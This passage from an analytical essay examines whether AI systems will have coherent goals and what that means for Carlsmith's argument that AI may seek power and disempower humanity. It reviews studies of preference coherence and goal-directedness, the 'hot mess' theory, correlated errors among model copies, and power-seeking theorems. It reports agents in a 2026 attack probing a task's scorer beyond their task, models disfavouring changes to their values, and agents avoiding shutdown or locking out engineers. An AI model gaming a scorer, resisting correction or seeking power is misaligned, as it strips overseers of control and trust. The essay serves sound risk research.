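These invented numbers reproduce the paper's pattern of constant accuracy and rising error-incoherence, but the cause is the structure of the question, not anything particular to the model. Hägele and colleagues say they did not investigate the mechanism. The objection matters much more to someone who wants to infer that AI systems lose track of their goals as they think than to someone who only wants to know whether a long run will fail predictably, since the errors vary either way.

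Hägele and colleagues also offer a general reason to expect incoherence. They argue that a language model is a system that moves from state to state, and almost no such systems reliably optimise anything, so developers have to work hard to get one that does. RobertM responded with a passage written by Claude, arguing that almost no such systems produce grammatical English either, yet training produces it without much trouble. One of the paper's researchers replied that this was the point, since every interesting property takes work. Both seem right, but if so, the rarity of systems that optimise is no reason to think that goal pursuit will be harder to train than other properties.

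The paper's researchers state the most important limit on its conclusion. Part of a model's bias can come from training that rewards the wrong thing, and they believe their tasks were largely free of this problem. They worry that this part will come to dominate the error as models improve. The Hugging Face attack may be an example, because nearly all the agents that Wijk and colleagues sampled seem to have aimed to get information about the scorer. The agents were exchanging messages, so they were not independent runs, but their misbehaviour was far from random.

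### Do a model's preferences fit together?

Error-incoherence comes closest to measuring whether a model gives the same answer to the same question on every attempt, which is a narrow kind of constancy. Studies of preferences come closer to measuring coherence in the sense used in the money-pump arguments. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 23 language models for coherent preferences. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and repeatedly asked each model which of two it would prefer.

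The researchers then tried to explain the choices with utilities. Because a model does not always answer in the same way, they gave each outcome a range of utilities with an average, μ, and a variance, σ². The model's chance of preferring outcome x to outcome y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) ÷ √(σx² + σy²)),

where Φ turns the result into a probability using the normal distribution. If the parrot has an average utility of 1, a goldfish has an average utility of 0, and both have a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the parrot about 84 per cent of the time.

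This formula predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. Larger models also had fewer circular preferences. A model that chose at random between each pair of three outcomes would have circular preferences a quarter of the time, but the largest models had them less than 1 per cent of the time. Expected utility theory also requires the utility of a gamble to equal the average utility of its possible results, and larger models came closer to meeting this requirement.

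Two other tests went beyond preference coherence. One used 20 situations in which an earlier state makes a good or bad ending more likely. Larger models tended to value the earlier states according to their likely endings, as an agent that cares about outcomes would. This pattern disappeared when the researchers replaced the probabilities with unrealistic ones. In the other test, models answered open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a burning museum. The largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

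Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have already emerged in AI models. They found that larger models were less willing to accept future changes to their strongest preferences, which would concern a defender of the risk argument, but also tended to be more averse to gaining power by force. These findings all come from models' answers to questions about imaginary situations. A model whose answers favor keeping its current values might still do nothing to prevent a change, and the researchers say their results do not show models actively resisting.

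The method also hides one kind of inconsistency. The researchers asked each question with the options in both orders and pooled the answers. If a model always picks whichever outcome comes first, the pooled result is an even split, which counts as indifference in the utility model. Pooling is a sensible way to remove a bias towards the first option, but the low rate of circular preferences therefore describes the model's average tendency rather than its individual answers.

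By contrast, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, found significant incoherence even in the most capable models, and did not find that coherence emerges with capability. Models with reasoning switched on were less incoherent than the same kind of models with it switched off. This result does not contradict the finding that longer runs have more variable errors, because the two studies measure different things, and it is closer to the finding that a larger reasoning budget slightly reduces error-incoherence. It also suggests that a money-pump argument about advanced AI would have to rely on reflection more than on size.

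### Do preferences survive a change of wording?

A model could have coherent preferences in one setting and different ones in another, as a theorist who expects context-dependent values would predict. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reviews earlier work on this question. When researchers gave models questionnaires designed for people, such as political or personality tests, incidental changes to the language, question order or answer format shifted the results significantly. Preferences over the 500 outcomes were much more robust, and stayed coherent when researchers translated the questions into seven languages, rephrased them, changed the labels or added unrelated text.

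These changes affect only the form of a question. A change in the situation it describes may matter more. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) tests this by giving 30 models choices between a short-term and a long-term option, at ten time horizons and in eight scenarios, such as choosing as the head of a household. Some models barely changed their preferences between scenarios, but others moved by more than 20 percentage points. Most models gave the same answer whether the options were labelled "a" and "b" or "x" and "y", but several families of models became less stable at certain horizons.

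This bears on two parts of Carlsmith's argument. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o discounted delayed money much as people do, steeply at first and then more gradually, and on that basis suggested that larger models put considerable weight on the future. But if that weight depends on whether the model is choosing for a household or for somebody else, one discount curve does not describe its time horizon. However, a scenario can also give a model a good reason to choose differently, since a household that needs to pay rent next week should care more about the short term. A shift between scenarios is therefore weaker evidence of inconsistency than a shift caused by changing a label.

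A more recent proposal treats inconsistent preferences as a mixture of consistent ones. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) interprets unstable and circular choices as a sign that a model contains more than one ranking. An example with the travel assistant shows how this could work. Suppose it has three rankings of flights, and each one is active a third of the time:

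- cheap, then early, then direct;
- early, then direct, then cheap;
- direct, then cheap, then early.

An AI assistant might rank flights in three ways, using each a third of the time. It could prefer cheap to early to direct, early to direct to cheap, or direct to cheap to early. None of these rankings is circular. But the assistant picks a cheap flight over an early one, an early one over a direct one, and a direct one over a cheap one, each two times out of three. A researcher who records only its usual choice from each pair will conclude that it has circular preferences.

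If this is how models work, a high rate of circular preferences shows that a model's goals change, not that it lacks coherent goals at any given moment. Carlsmith's prediction about power doesn't require constant goals. The idea resembles shard theory, but shard theorists would add that the context determines which ranking is active. If chance determined the active ranking, the assistant would find it harder to keep to a plan than if the ranking stayed the same throughout a job.

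### How hard do models work towards a goal?

Preferences between described outcomes do not show whether a model will make an effort to bring an outcome about. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues measured this more directly. They define goal-directedness as a model's tendency to use its resources and abilities to achieve a given goal. This separates trying from succeeding, because a weak model that does its best is fully goal-directed and a strong one that slacks is not. Their formula is

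Goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (best result its abilities allow − random result).

Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of several blocks. Choosing blocks at random gives an average height of 15 centimetres, and the model would reach 18 if it made full use of its ability to measure the blocks. If it reaches 17, it has gained 2 of the possible 3 centimetres over random choice, so its goal-directedness is 2 ÷ 3, or about 0.67. A less skilful model that reaches 17, the most its ability allows, scores 1.

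The researchers tested each model on parts of the task separately to find out what it could do. Each measurement of a block was slightly wrong, so a careful model would measure each block several times and average the results. In other tasks, the model had to divide blocks into two towers of similar height, and sometimes build them while the program occasionally changed the model's actions or showed it an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia.

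Most of the models were not fully goal-directed. Every model measured the blocks fewer times when measuring was one step in a larger task, and this usually led to worse towers. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then took only one measurement. GPT-4o followed building instructions almost perfectly when that was its only task, but did no better than other models when it also had to decide what to build. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but not enough to make it use its full ability.

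Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. The models ranked in roughly the same order on each task, and also on separate tests, such as whether a model would rebuild a tower after it fell. Everitt and colleagues take this as a sign that goal-directedness is a property of the model and not just of the task. But all the tasks involved blocks, the models date from spring 2025 or earlier, and the researchers left out models that reason at length before acting, because these often made up the program's replies.

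The formula mostly measures outcome-direction towards a goal in the prompt, along with some execution coherence in tasks with several steps. Everitt and colleagues note that it doesn't cover goals a model acquired in training. For instance, a model may have learned to keep its answers short, and if it gives up measuring for this reason, it could be pursuing its own goal quite consistently. A low score is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks goals. A high score is evidence that a model has task-scoped objectives, which are enough for some kinds of power-seeking, but not that it has any goal that lasts beyond the task.

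Measuring a goal that nobody has specified is harder, because any behaviour is optimal for some goal. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) proposes checking whether a system's behaviour is close to optimal for many simple reward functions that give a reward in only a few situations. This excludes the artificial utility functions Shah used to show that even a twitching robot maximises something. But Xu and Rivera tested the idea only in very small simulated environments, and nobody could list all the relevant rewards for a language model that works on a company's computers.

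*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines behavioural tests with evidence from inside the model. Behaviour alone can mislead, since an agent that has a goal may still fail because it lacks the ability to achieve it. The researchers therefore changed an agent's surroundings in controlled ways and also checked whether they could read information about its goal from its internal activity, before and after it reasoned. The agent coped well with changes that left the task equally difficult, and with tasks that required it to achieve an intermediate goal first. But it did worse on harder versions, and irrelevant objects that looked like goals influenced its behaviour.

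That last result resembles the mouse in the maze, which responded to its straight-line distance from the cheese, ignoring the walls. An agent that handles intermediate goals well has one of the abilities needed to seek power. But if a misleading cue can also draw it off course, its behaviour in an unfamiliar setting will depend partly on the cues there, and an observer who knows only its assigned goal will sometimes predict its behaviour wrongly.

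## Would an incoherent agent be too self-defeating to cause a catastrophe?

Suppose AI systems become far more capable than people but stay as easy to distract as the agents in these experiments. They might start one bid for power, then abandon it for another and undo the first. Their incoherence would then protect people even if nobody had learned how to give AI the right objectives.

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023) made an argument of this kind in a blog post three years before the error-incoherence paper he worked on. He argues that the usual fear of misaligned AI depends on an unstated assumption that a superintelligent system will also be "supercoherent", or much more coherent than any person or human institution. He proposes instead that the smarter an agent is, the less coherent its behaviour tends to be, which he calls the hot mess theory of intelligence.

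His main example is people, who seem to be the smartest creatures on the planet yet pursue inconsistent, changing goals and sabotage themselves. He adds that language models that behave unexpectedly are almost never pursuing a clear goal in place of their instructions. Usually they are doing something badly thought out that a small change in the prompt would alter. He also points out that requiring everything a system does to serve one goal is a very strong constraint, which should become harder to meet as the system becomes more complex.

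The remark about language models was fair in March 2023 but is now outdated. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 spent days looking for information about a scorer, though nobody had asked them to.

### The survey behind the theory

Sohl-Dickstein's evidence is the small survey that Hägele and colleagues later reprinted. He recruited 14 acquaintances who had done research in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Four of them drew up the lists, and the others, along with one of the four, did the ranking. He didn't tell them his theory, he shuffled the lists, and he asked each person to rank by intelligence or by coherence, but not both, so that nobody's view of how the two are related could shape the answers.

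The raters largely agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence, so Sohl-Dickstein suspects they interpreted the coherence question differently. He also suggests that people may rate clever things as incoherent because they can't follow what those things are doing. For example, crows might be as coherent as sea anemones but seem less so because we understand fewer of their actions.

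Readers on the forum LessWrong raised further problems with Sohl-Dickstein's post, *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*. One imagined an oak tree in a box with a lever that dispenses water. The tree never pulls the lever when it needs water, yet it seems more coherent than a rat because its behaviour has a simpler description. The same reader thought the result for organisations came from how they got onto the list. An organisation can become well known by being intelligent or coherent, but few people have heard of those that are neither. Intelligence and coherence would therefore tend to be negatively correlated among famous organisations even if they were unrelated in organisations generally.

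Sohl-Dickstein calls the survey a pilot and its results suggestive. The survey gives little reason to expect incoherent superintelligence. The theory could still be true, but his conclusion also depends on inferring safety from incoherence.

### Capability multiplied by coherence

Sohl-Dickstein himself describes how that step could fail. An entity might become less coherent yet better at achieving its objectives. He suggests that its effective capability toward an objective is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it uses coherently. If total capability grows fast enough, effective capability rises even as that fraction falls.

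The table compares a modest but steady system with a very capable but erratic one. The units are invented.

| | Total capability | Fraction used coherently | Effective capability | Effort left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady system | 40 | 90% | 36 | 4 |
| Erratic system | 1,000 | 5% | 50 | 950 |

The erratic system wastes almost all of its capability but still has more coherent capability than the other system. Its coherent fraction would have to be below 3.6 per cent to cancel its 25-fold advantage in total capability. We can't determine from the survey whether coherence falls that fast, because the survey ranks entities without measuring the differences between them.

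The product also treats the leftover effort as harmless waste. If a tenth of the erratic system's leftover effort went into undoing its own work, 95 units would work against the 50 it put toward its goal, and it would achieve nothing. The steady system would lose only 0.4 units. So the self-defeat argument requires AI systems to work against themselves, which is a stronger claim than that they lack focus. Effort in random directions would seldom undo a particular plan. But the travel assistant's cost and arrival shards could regularly undo each other's work, because both act on the same spending limit. Self-defeat is therefore most likely where a system's conflicting aims concern the same thing.

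For long plans, however, the product overrates an erratic system, because one lapse can ruin a plan even if every other step is excellent. Greater capability helps only if it makes lapses rarer, repairs them or shortens the plan. If a system lapses at 1 per cent of steps, finding a route with 20 steps instead of 200 would raise its chance of finishing from about 13 to about 82 per cent.

One LessWrong commenter proposes calling the product of intelligence and coherence "general competence", and thinks the classic arguments about AI risk would survive if this term replaced "intelligence" in them. Developers train AI to do things for people, so they select for general competence and not for intelligence alone. An AI too erratic to take over the world would also struggle to compete in the marketplace. This is a good reason to expect coherence on the work customers pay for, but a weaker reason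 to expect it elsewhere, because a system could be very competent at jobs that last a day and still fail at a year-long plan that people were trying to stop.

### People and amoebas

A commenter called gwern thinks the argument fails whatever the numbers are, because it relies on the false premise that a powerful agent can harm a weaker one only if it is also more coherent. To show this, gwern rewrites Sohl-Dickstein's post from the point of view of amoebas. People have far more mixed and changeable aims than amoebas do, yet they kill amoebas whenever they pour bleach down a drain, usually without noticing. Sohl-Dickstein's raters put the US Congress near the bottom for coherence, but the raters must still obey its laws.

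This reconstruction is a little unfair to Sohl-Dickstein, who denies that AI is likely to pursue a wrong goal with superhuman competence but does not claim that a powerful, incoherent AI would be harmless. Amoebas also can't notice that people are dangerous or switch people off. The comparison therefore fits a system vastly more powerful than people, but it applies less well to the first erratic systems that are somewhat better than people at a few powerful tasks.

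Gwern's point about a weaker premise is harder to answer. Someone could claim only that an incoherent agent is less dangerous than its power suggests, but they would then have to say how much less and show that existing estimates of its power don't already account for incoherence. Many of them do. METR's time horizons, for example, depend on whether a model finishes a task, so they already reflect any performance it loses by contradicting itself. Discounting them again would count the same weakness twice.

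Another commenter suggests asking how much influence a system has on its surroundings instead of how coherent its goals are. Helicopters and roads would almost never arise by accident, yet people build both despite their inconsistencies. The commenter thinks the risk argument needs only systems that pursue objectives, even if those objectives are complicated and hard to understand.

In the discussion of *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a reader explains why Sohl-Dickstein's raters could be right about coherence and we should still not be reassured. The reader defines "relative coherence" as how well an agent coordinates its parts compared with what a small rearrangement could achieve. Google probably had more of it with ten employees than it has now, but it now has far more "absolute coherence", the ability to put many things together at all. Similarly, a worm probably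 has more relative coherence than people do, but a newborn orca civilisation would be safer next to the worm.

Human success may owe little to any individual, which complicates using it as evidence. Grace compares Alice, a Stone Age genius who struggles all day to get a pot of water, with Bob, an average person today who can have drinks delivered from across the ocean. Bob's power comes from discoveries that other people made and passed on, and from coordination with strangers. On this view, people could be erratic and still succeed because their societies kept much of what worked. One erratic AI would not automatically have this advantage, but a large number of AI systems that shared their discoveries might.

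### Corporations and states

Corporations are a test of what large groups of inconsistent people do. Grace rewrites the argument for AI risk with corporations in place of AI. In this version, corporations are goal-directed because goal-directed behaviour is valuable, their goals differ from humanity's, and their abilities far exceed any individual's, so they will probably take control of the future. But corporations have existed for a long time, and though they seek power and cause problems, people have broadly kept them under control. Grace therefore thinks the original argument proves too much.

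She considers the reply that corporations are safe for special reasons, either because they consist of people who can rein them in or because they aren't smart or coherent enough. She answers that the argument about AI then has to include these conditions and show that AI differs. If incoherence keeps corporations manageable, for instance, a defender of the risk argument has to show that AI will be more coherent than corporations are.

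*Governments pose larger risks than corporations* replies that Grace picked the wrong organisations. The American and Chinese governments are much more powerful than any company, so if power is dangerous, the danger should show in governments. Some governments have seized great power and brought disaster on many people, and some have built nuclear arsenals that have apparently come close to use several times. Corporations may seem less dangerous partly because governments would not let them keep such weapons. Still, the paper concludes that it is unclear whether the record of governments supports the risk argument or undermines it, since no government has ever ruled everybody and none seems to last for ever.

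Neither the record of states nor that of corporations supports the idea that an agent needs a unified goal to seek power. States build armies and annex territory even though their ministries compete and their leaders change. Rivals of similar strength limit the damage that states and corporations do, and so do employees who refuse orders or leak documents. States also limit the damage that corporations do. These checks would work on AI only if no system or group of systems became much stronger than everyone else, and if people inside the systems could still refuse orders. Corporations also work only as fast as their staff, which gives regulators time to react.

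### When copies cancel each other's errors

Sohl-Dickstein noticed that raters rated organisations differently from individuals, and suggested that internal rules may let a company direct many people towards a more coherent goal than they could manage alone. If he is right, we can't infer that a group of AI systems will be incoherent just because each member is.

Voting shows how this could work. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) proposes making language models reliable enough for business by having copies vote on answers. The method assumes that the copies make errors independently, that each is right more than half the time, and that copies that are wrong tend to give different wrong answers. Under these conditions, a majority is right more often than any one copy.

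The same arithmetic applies to what copies are inclined to do. Suppose some copies of the travel assistant vote on whether to use the manager's password, and each copy's vote varies randomly from one time to the next.

| Chance that one copy votes to use the password | Chance that a majority of 15 does | Chance that a majority of 101 does |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 21% | 2% |
| 60% | 79% | 98% |

One copy is erratic in either case, but the group of 101 is almost perfectly predictable. Voting removes the random part of the copies' behaviour and keeps the part they share. If they share a slight inclination to break the rules, the group will break them nearly every time. Ensembling reduced error-incoherence in Hägele and colleagues' experiments for the same reason, and would do so whether the remaining bias was good or bad.

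In practice, the shared part of the errors is large even between different models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions and found that when models failed a question, they chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model, although at least one model answered correctly on 98.4 per cent. A vote that includes weak models can do worse than the best model even if their errors are independent, so the 87 per cent figure is better evidence of shared errors than the comparison of scores.

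In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of three models forecasting real events had an average correlation of 0.77, against about 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. If the correlation stayed at 0.77 as more models were added, averaging their forecasts would remove at most 23 per cent of the variance in their errors. Some correlation is unavoidable because an event that nobody expected makes every forecaster wrong at once, but this applies to humans too. In *Hidden Clones* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, 17 models had the statistical weight of fewer than three independent voters.

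Greater capability doesn't seem to solve this. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that errors were more correlated among more accurate models. The evidence is mixed on whether using models from different developers helps. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that models from the same developer shared more errors, but *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that models acting as judges were about as correlated across developers as within one. Copies of a single model would presumably share even more errors, since they differ only by chance and in what each has read.

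Some arrangements of copies multiply errors instead of cancelling them. If 20 copies each do a different part of a job, no copy can outvote another that gets its part wrong. With an error rate of 2 per cent per copy, at least one part will be wrong about 33 per cent of the time, nearly 17 times the rate for one copy. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) calls this ratio *error amplification*. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) proves that, for independent workers, the ratio can't exceed the number of copies. It also cites measured values of 17.2 for agents working independently and 4.4 for agents with a central coordinator, which can catch some of the mistakes.

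Copies that read one another's work can also spread a mistake. In the model of this process in *From Spark to Fire* (2026), an error grows at first if

β × ρ(A) > δ,

where β is the rate at which an agent picks up the error from each agent it reads, δ is the rate at which agents drop it, and ρ(A) measures how densely the agents are connected. If every agent reads the same number of others, ρ(A) is simply that number. With β at 0.1 and δ at 0.3, an error would die out among agents that each read two others and spread among agents that each read five. When the researchers fitted one version of the model to agents working through a central hub, δ came out at zero and the error reached every agent.

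A well-designed system can avoid both problems. The method in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) breaks a task into the smallest possible steps, corrects errors at each one, and discards outputs whose form suggests that copies of the model may be making the same mistake. So a developer can combine models that could not follow a very long plan themselves into a system that can. This suits tasks that somebody can split into small steps with checkable answers. It is less clear how a covert plan for power could meet that condition, since a step such as winning an official's trust has no agreed right answer and can't easily be tried again.

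Cancellation also doesn't prevent rare disasters. If an insurer's policies each vary independently by about £1,000, 100 policies vary by about £10,000 in total, and 10,000 policies by about £100,000. The variation in the average per policy falls from £100 to £10, but the insurer's possible loss grows tenfold. gwern uses insurance to make this point about powerful agents, whose worst outcomes can become more destructive even while their behaviour on average becomes steadier. If one run in ten million does something disastrous and a company makes 20 million runs a day, it should expect two disasters a day, which the ordinary behaviour of the other runs does not undo.

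### Accidents and other disasters without AI goals

Sohl-Dickstein expects incoherent AI to cause harms closer to industrial accidents or misinformation than to a takeover. In his criticism of the 2026 paper, RobertM quotes the researchers' example of an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry and lets the reactor melt down.

He also thinks these failures are less likely to surprise anyone. A coherent AI with a slightly wrong goal might cooperate until its goal conflicted with what people wanted, whereas an incoherent one would be obviously so throughout development. This is plausible for frequent failures, but a developer who tests a system 10,000 times has only about a one in a thousand chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in ten million runs.

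Most accidents are also local, and people can recover from them. For an accident to end human civilisation, somebody would have to put an erratic system in charge of something with global reach, such as nuclear weapons or work on dangerous pathogens. The near misses with nuclear weapons show that such accidents could happen without AI, and adding systems that occasionally act senselessly could make them more likely.

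Sohl-Dickstein lists other disasters that he finds at least as plausible as a takeover by misaligned AI. All sides in a world war might use AI to aim weapons of mass destruction at civilians, or terrorists might use it to develop such weapons. AI might outcompete people at all paid work until they could no longer afford food. A powerful state might ask an obedient superintelligent AI to make everyone permanently compliant. In the last case the AI could be perfectly coherent, because the dangerous goal belongs to the state.

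These arguments all differ from Carlsmith's, which is about unintended power-seeking. Even if the distracted AI's meltdown cost more than a trillion dollars, it would not count towards his fourth premise, because the AI was not seeking power. Someone who doubts that AI will have coherent goals can therefore reject his argument and still be very worried about accidents, war or economic displacement, but those dangers do not support his premises.

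The two kinds of danger also call for different precautions. Engineers can prepare for a meltdown with alarms, spare equipment and an operator who can take over, because a meltdown does not respond to their plans. A system trying to stay in control may disable the alarm first, just as the grid system, on the strong reading, locks the engineers out.

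## How much of the six-premise argument depends on coherent goals?

Carlsmith's argument depends on AI systems trying to gain power, so a reactor meltdown caused by a distracted AI would not support it. But his six premises differ greatly in what they require of a system's goals. Some could be true of a system that wants something new in every conversation, and the third is easier to defend if AI goals vary than if they stay constant. The table gives the probability he assigned to each premise in 2021, assuming the earlier ones are true, and the kinds of coherence the premise requires.

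| Premise | Probability | Coherence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | Some outcome-direction and execution coherence while a task lasts |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | The same as premise 1 |
| 3. Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 40% | Outcome-direction in at least some situations |
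| 4. Some seek power and do over a trillion dollars of damage | 65% | Outcome-direction, and execution coherence for as long as each attempt lasts |
| 5. This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | Constancy over years, or something that does the same job |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | None |

None of the six premises requires fully coherent preferences, meaning a utility function that covers every outcome. The case for the fourth premise assumes that a system gives more weight to more likely results, but an agent with many gaps and conflicts in its preferences can do that.

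### Premises 1 and 2: people build planners

The 65 per cent estimate for the first premise comes mainly from a forecast of how fast AI will progress, so evidence that models have changeable goals gives little reason to lower it. A system that outperforms the best humans at research or hacking has to carry out plans of some length. The advanced capability in the premise therefore already requires a modest amount of execution coherence.

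Carlsmith's 20 per cent doubt about the second premise is mostly about whether planning is as useful as it seems, since collections of specialised programs that don't plan might do the work instead. But he defines incentives broadly. If people will pay for tables, and tables are cheapest to make from flammable wood, he counts them as having an incentive to make flammable tables, even if they would happily buy fireproof ones.

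A defender could use this to answer the dilemma about the word "objectives". If the cheapest way to train a good planner also gives it lasting goals, then people have an incentive, in this broad sense, to build systems with lasting goals, even if every customer would prefer a system without them. The second premise would then be true on both the thick and thin readings of "objectives". But someone would have to show that training works this way, and the experiments on goal drift and goal-directedness cannot do so, because they mostly test goals that researchers put in the prompt.

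### Premise 3: one bad situation is enough

Under the third premise, a safe system must not seek power in unintended ways on any input it meets in use, so variable goals make safe systems harder to build.

Suppose the travel assistant will meet 1,000 kinds of situation, and each objective it learns in training has a 0.5 per cent chance of being faulty in a way that makes gaining power useful. If it learns one objective for all 1,000 situations, it has a 99.5 per cent chance of being safe in all of them. If it learns a separate objective for each, and these are independent, the chance that all of them are safe is 0.995^1000, or about 0.7 per cent, and on average five will be faulty.

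The scattered faults are also harder to find. A tester who tries 100 of the situations will notice a fault that is present everywhere, unless the assistant hides it, but has a 59 per cent chance of missing all five scattered faults. These numbers exaggerate the difference, because learned values carry over between similar situations and so are not independent. Still, a critic who says that AI values depend on context is giving a reason to accept the third premise. Variable goals do limit each fault to a few situations, but that matters more for the fourth and fifth premises.

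Lasting goals do matter when an unsafe system looks attractive because it is pretending to be safe. Carlsmith describes this as fairly specific behaviour, since the system has to care about what happens after its release, expect to gain enough from being released, and keep up the deception while people look for it. An assistant that wants only to get tonight's traveller home has no reason to do any of this. But he also lists ways an unsafe system could look attractive without deception. Developers may overestimate how well they can predict or control a very profitable system, and less cautious companies may release one they know is risky, which puts pressure on the rest.

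His 40 per cent is the joint lowest of the six probabilities. He thinks training hard against visible power-seeking might help a lot, and he is unsure how common deception will be. Someone who rules out lasting goals should therefore lower the figure somewhat, because that removes one route, but has no reason to set it near zero.

### From useful power to catastrophic power

The third premise is that designers will often get objectives wrong, and the fourth is that wrong objectives will lead to serious power-seeking. Thorstad examines the connection between them, separating three claims: Goal Realization (power would help with many goals), Goal Pursuit (many agents would seek it) and Catastrophic Goal Pursuit (they would seek it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity).

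The coherence objection concerns the step from Goal Realization to Goal Pursuit, because many arguments for this step treat artificial agents as optimisers of goals. Thorstad's own objection is that an agent usually has several goals and will not sacrifice all the others to one of them. He gives the example of a bank he would not rob. He adds that very few people want to rule the world, partly because most people find the idea unappealing.

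A common argument for Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is that people will soon deploy many misaligned agents, and that such agents would seek power to a catastrophic degree. Thorstad replies that misalignment comes in degrees. An agent that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but nobody would expect it to overthrow humanity. The argument needs much stronger misalignment, and he describes two kinds. An agent might count the disempowerment of humanity as far less bad than it should, or it might value some other goal so highly that an achievable amount of it would outweigh the badness of disempowerment.

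Thorstad thinks the usual reasons for expecting misalignment do not establish anything this strong. One is that designers reward the wrong thing. In one experiment, an agent rewarded for seeing few dry tomatoes put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. Stuart Russell imagines a superintelligent system making the same kind of mistake: told to cure cancer as fast as possible, it gives everyone tumours so that it can test its drugs. Thorstad asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would do this if it were a superintelligent computer with that single aim. It said no, because this would cause unnecessary harm. He infers that systems with a good grasp of morality are much less likely to take a badly worded goal to extremes.

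GPT-4o's answer is good evidence of what it understands but weak evidence of what a model would do. Carlsmith argued in 2021 that more capable systems will probably understand human wishes, and that the hard part is getting them to pursue those wishes for their own sake. Many of the agents in the Hugging Face attack noted that the attack was outside the scope of their task and took part anyway. The attack, which happened a month after Thorstad's paper, counts against his confidence in moral understanding. But it does not show agents willing to disempower humanity, so his claim that no known failure comes close to the necessary degree still seems right.

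### What the power-seeking theorems assume

Informal arguments have persuaded few sceptics, so some researchers have tried to prove that agents will tend to seek power. Alex Turner and colleagues published the best-known theorem in 2021, a year before Turner and Quintin Pope set out shard theory. Carlsmith cites an earlier version of the theorem as a formal counterpart to his own argument.

In Thorstad's simplified presentation, the theorem concerns an agent that moves between a finite number of states. Each state gives a reward, and the agent discounts later rewards at a fixed rate, γ, between 0 and 1. Turner and colleagues define the power of a state, s, as

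Power(s) = ((1 − γ) ÷ γ) × average of (V(s) − R(s)).

Here V(s) is the most discounted reward the agent could collect starting from s, and R(s) is the reward for s itself. The average covers all the reward functions the agent might have, weighted by their probability. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent can no longer influence the state it is already in, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite when γ is close to 1. A state is powerful if an agent that starts there can do well under many different reward functions.

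A small example shows how the proof works. Suppose an agent can either let people switch it off, which is permanent, or enter a room and settle in any of three places. It is patient, so it cares only about where it ends up, and the four outcomes have four different rewards. Being off has the highest reward in six of the 24 ways to arrange those rewards, and one of the places in the room does in the other 18, so three quarters of the arrangements favour avoiding shutdown. Turner and colleagues prove a general version, in which the option that leads to more possibilities is at least as likely to be best under most rearrangements of the rewards.

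The agent in this theorem follows the best possible policy for one fixed reward function, so it has every kind of coherence. Its preferences fit a utility function, its goal never changes, it always carries out its plans, and it cares about the states it reaches. The theorem can show what such agents would tend to do, but critics of Carlsmith doubt that AI systems will be like this, and a proof that assumes they will be cannot answer that doubt. In 2022, Turner argued that trained systems will generally not pursue their reward, which makes it hard to read his theorem as a forecast about them.

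Thorstad raises three further objections that would apply even if AI systems were perfectly coherent.

First, the theorem suggests that agents will avoid being switched off, which helps explain why people could not stop an agent that was already trying to disempower them. It does not show that agents would try to disempower people. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents will accumulate resources at the expense of others, but an agent that collects resources to save whales or to help people also seeks power in their sense.

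The second is that designers could use the same reasoning to make agents safe. They could replace the off switch with a large network of harmless states, which Thorstad calls Dreamland, where an agent can do things like count sheep but can never leave. If Dreamland has ten places to settle and the room has three, then ten out of 13 rearrangements favour Dreamland. If a defender accepts that most agents would choose to count sheep, the shutdown problem has an easy solution. The defender could instead reply that a clever agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are much alike and value them similarly, but that reply gives up counting states, the method that produced the theorem's conclusion.

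The third is that shuffling an agent's rewards does not tell us what the agent will do. Thorstad would help an old lady across the road and would never rob her. He could also blackmail or murder her, so if we shuffled his values at random among these four outcomes, he would prefer a crime in three quarters of cases. Nobody would conclude that he is lucky not to be a criminal, because his values came from his upbringing and his capacity to learn. A trained AI's values likewise come from its training, which the theorem does not model.

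*Instrumental Divergence*, by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, reaches a related conclusion by asking what follows if we assume almost nothing about what an agent wants. According to Thorstad, Gallow shows that three constraints on those assumptions leave very few goals that agents in general would share. Gallow does find some tendency for agents to keep their options open. But disempowering humanity could close off options, since it would leave fewer agents to deal with, and an agent that prefers to keep its options open need not prefer to make them as secure as possible. Gallow and Thorstad both conclude that predicting harmful power-seeking requires more substantial assumptions about an agent's motives. Carlsmith's argument can still draw such assumptions from facts about training and demand, but we can no longer hope for a proof that works for almost any goal.

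### Premise 4: when does seeking power pay?

*A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* accepts part of this criticism and asks what would make a particular AI choose a takeover. Once the AI can plan and cares about later results, Carlsmith thinks its choice depends on five factors:

- *non-takeover satisfaction*, or how much it values its best option that involves no takeover;
- *ambition*, or how much it values the world it would have after a successful takeover;
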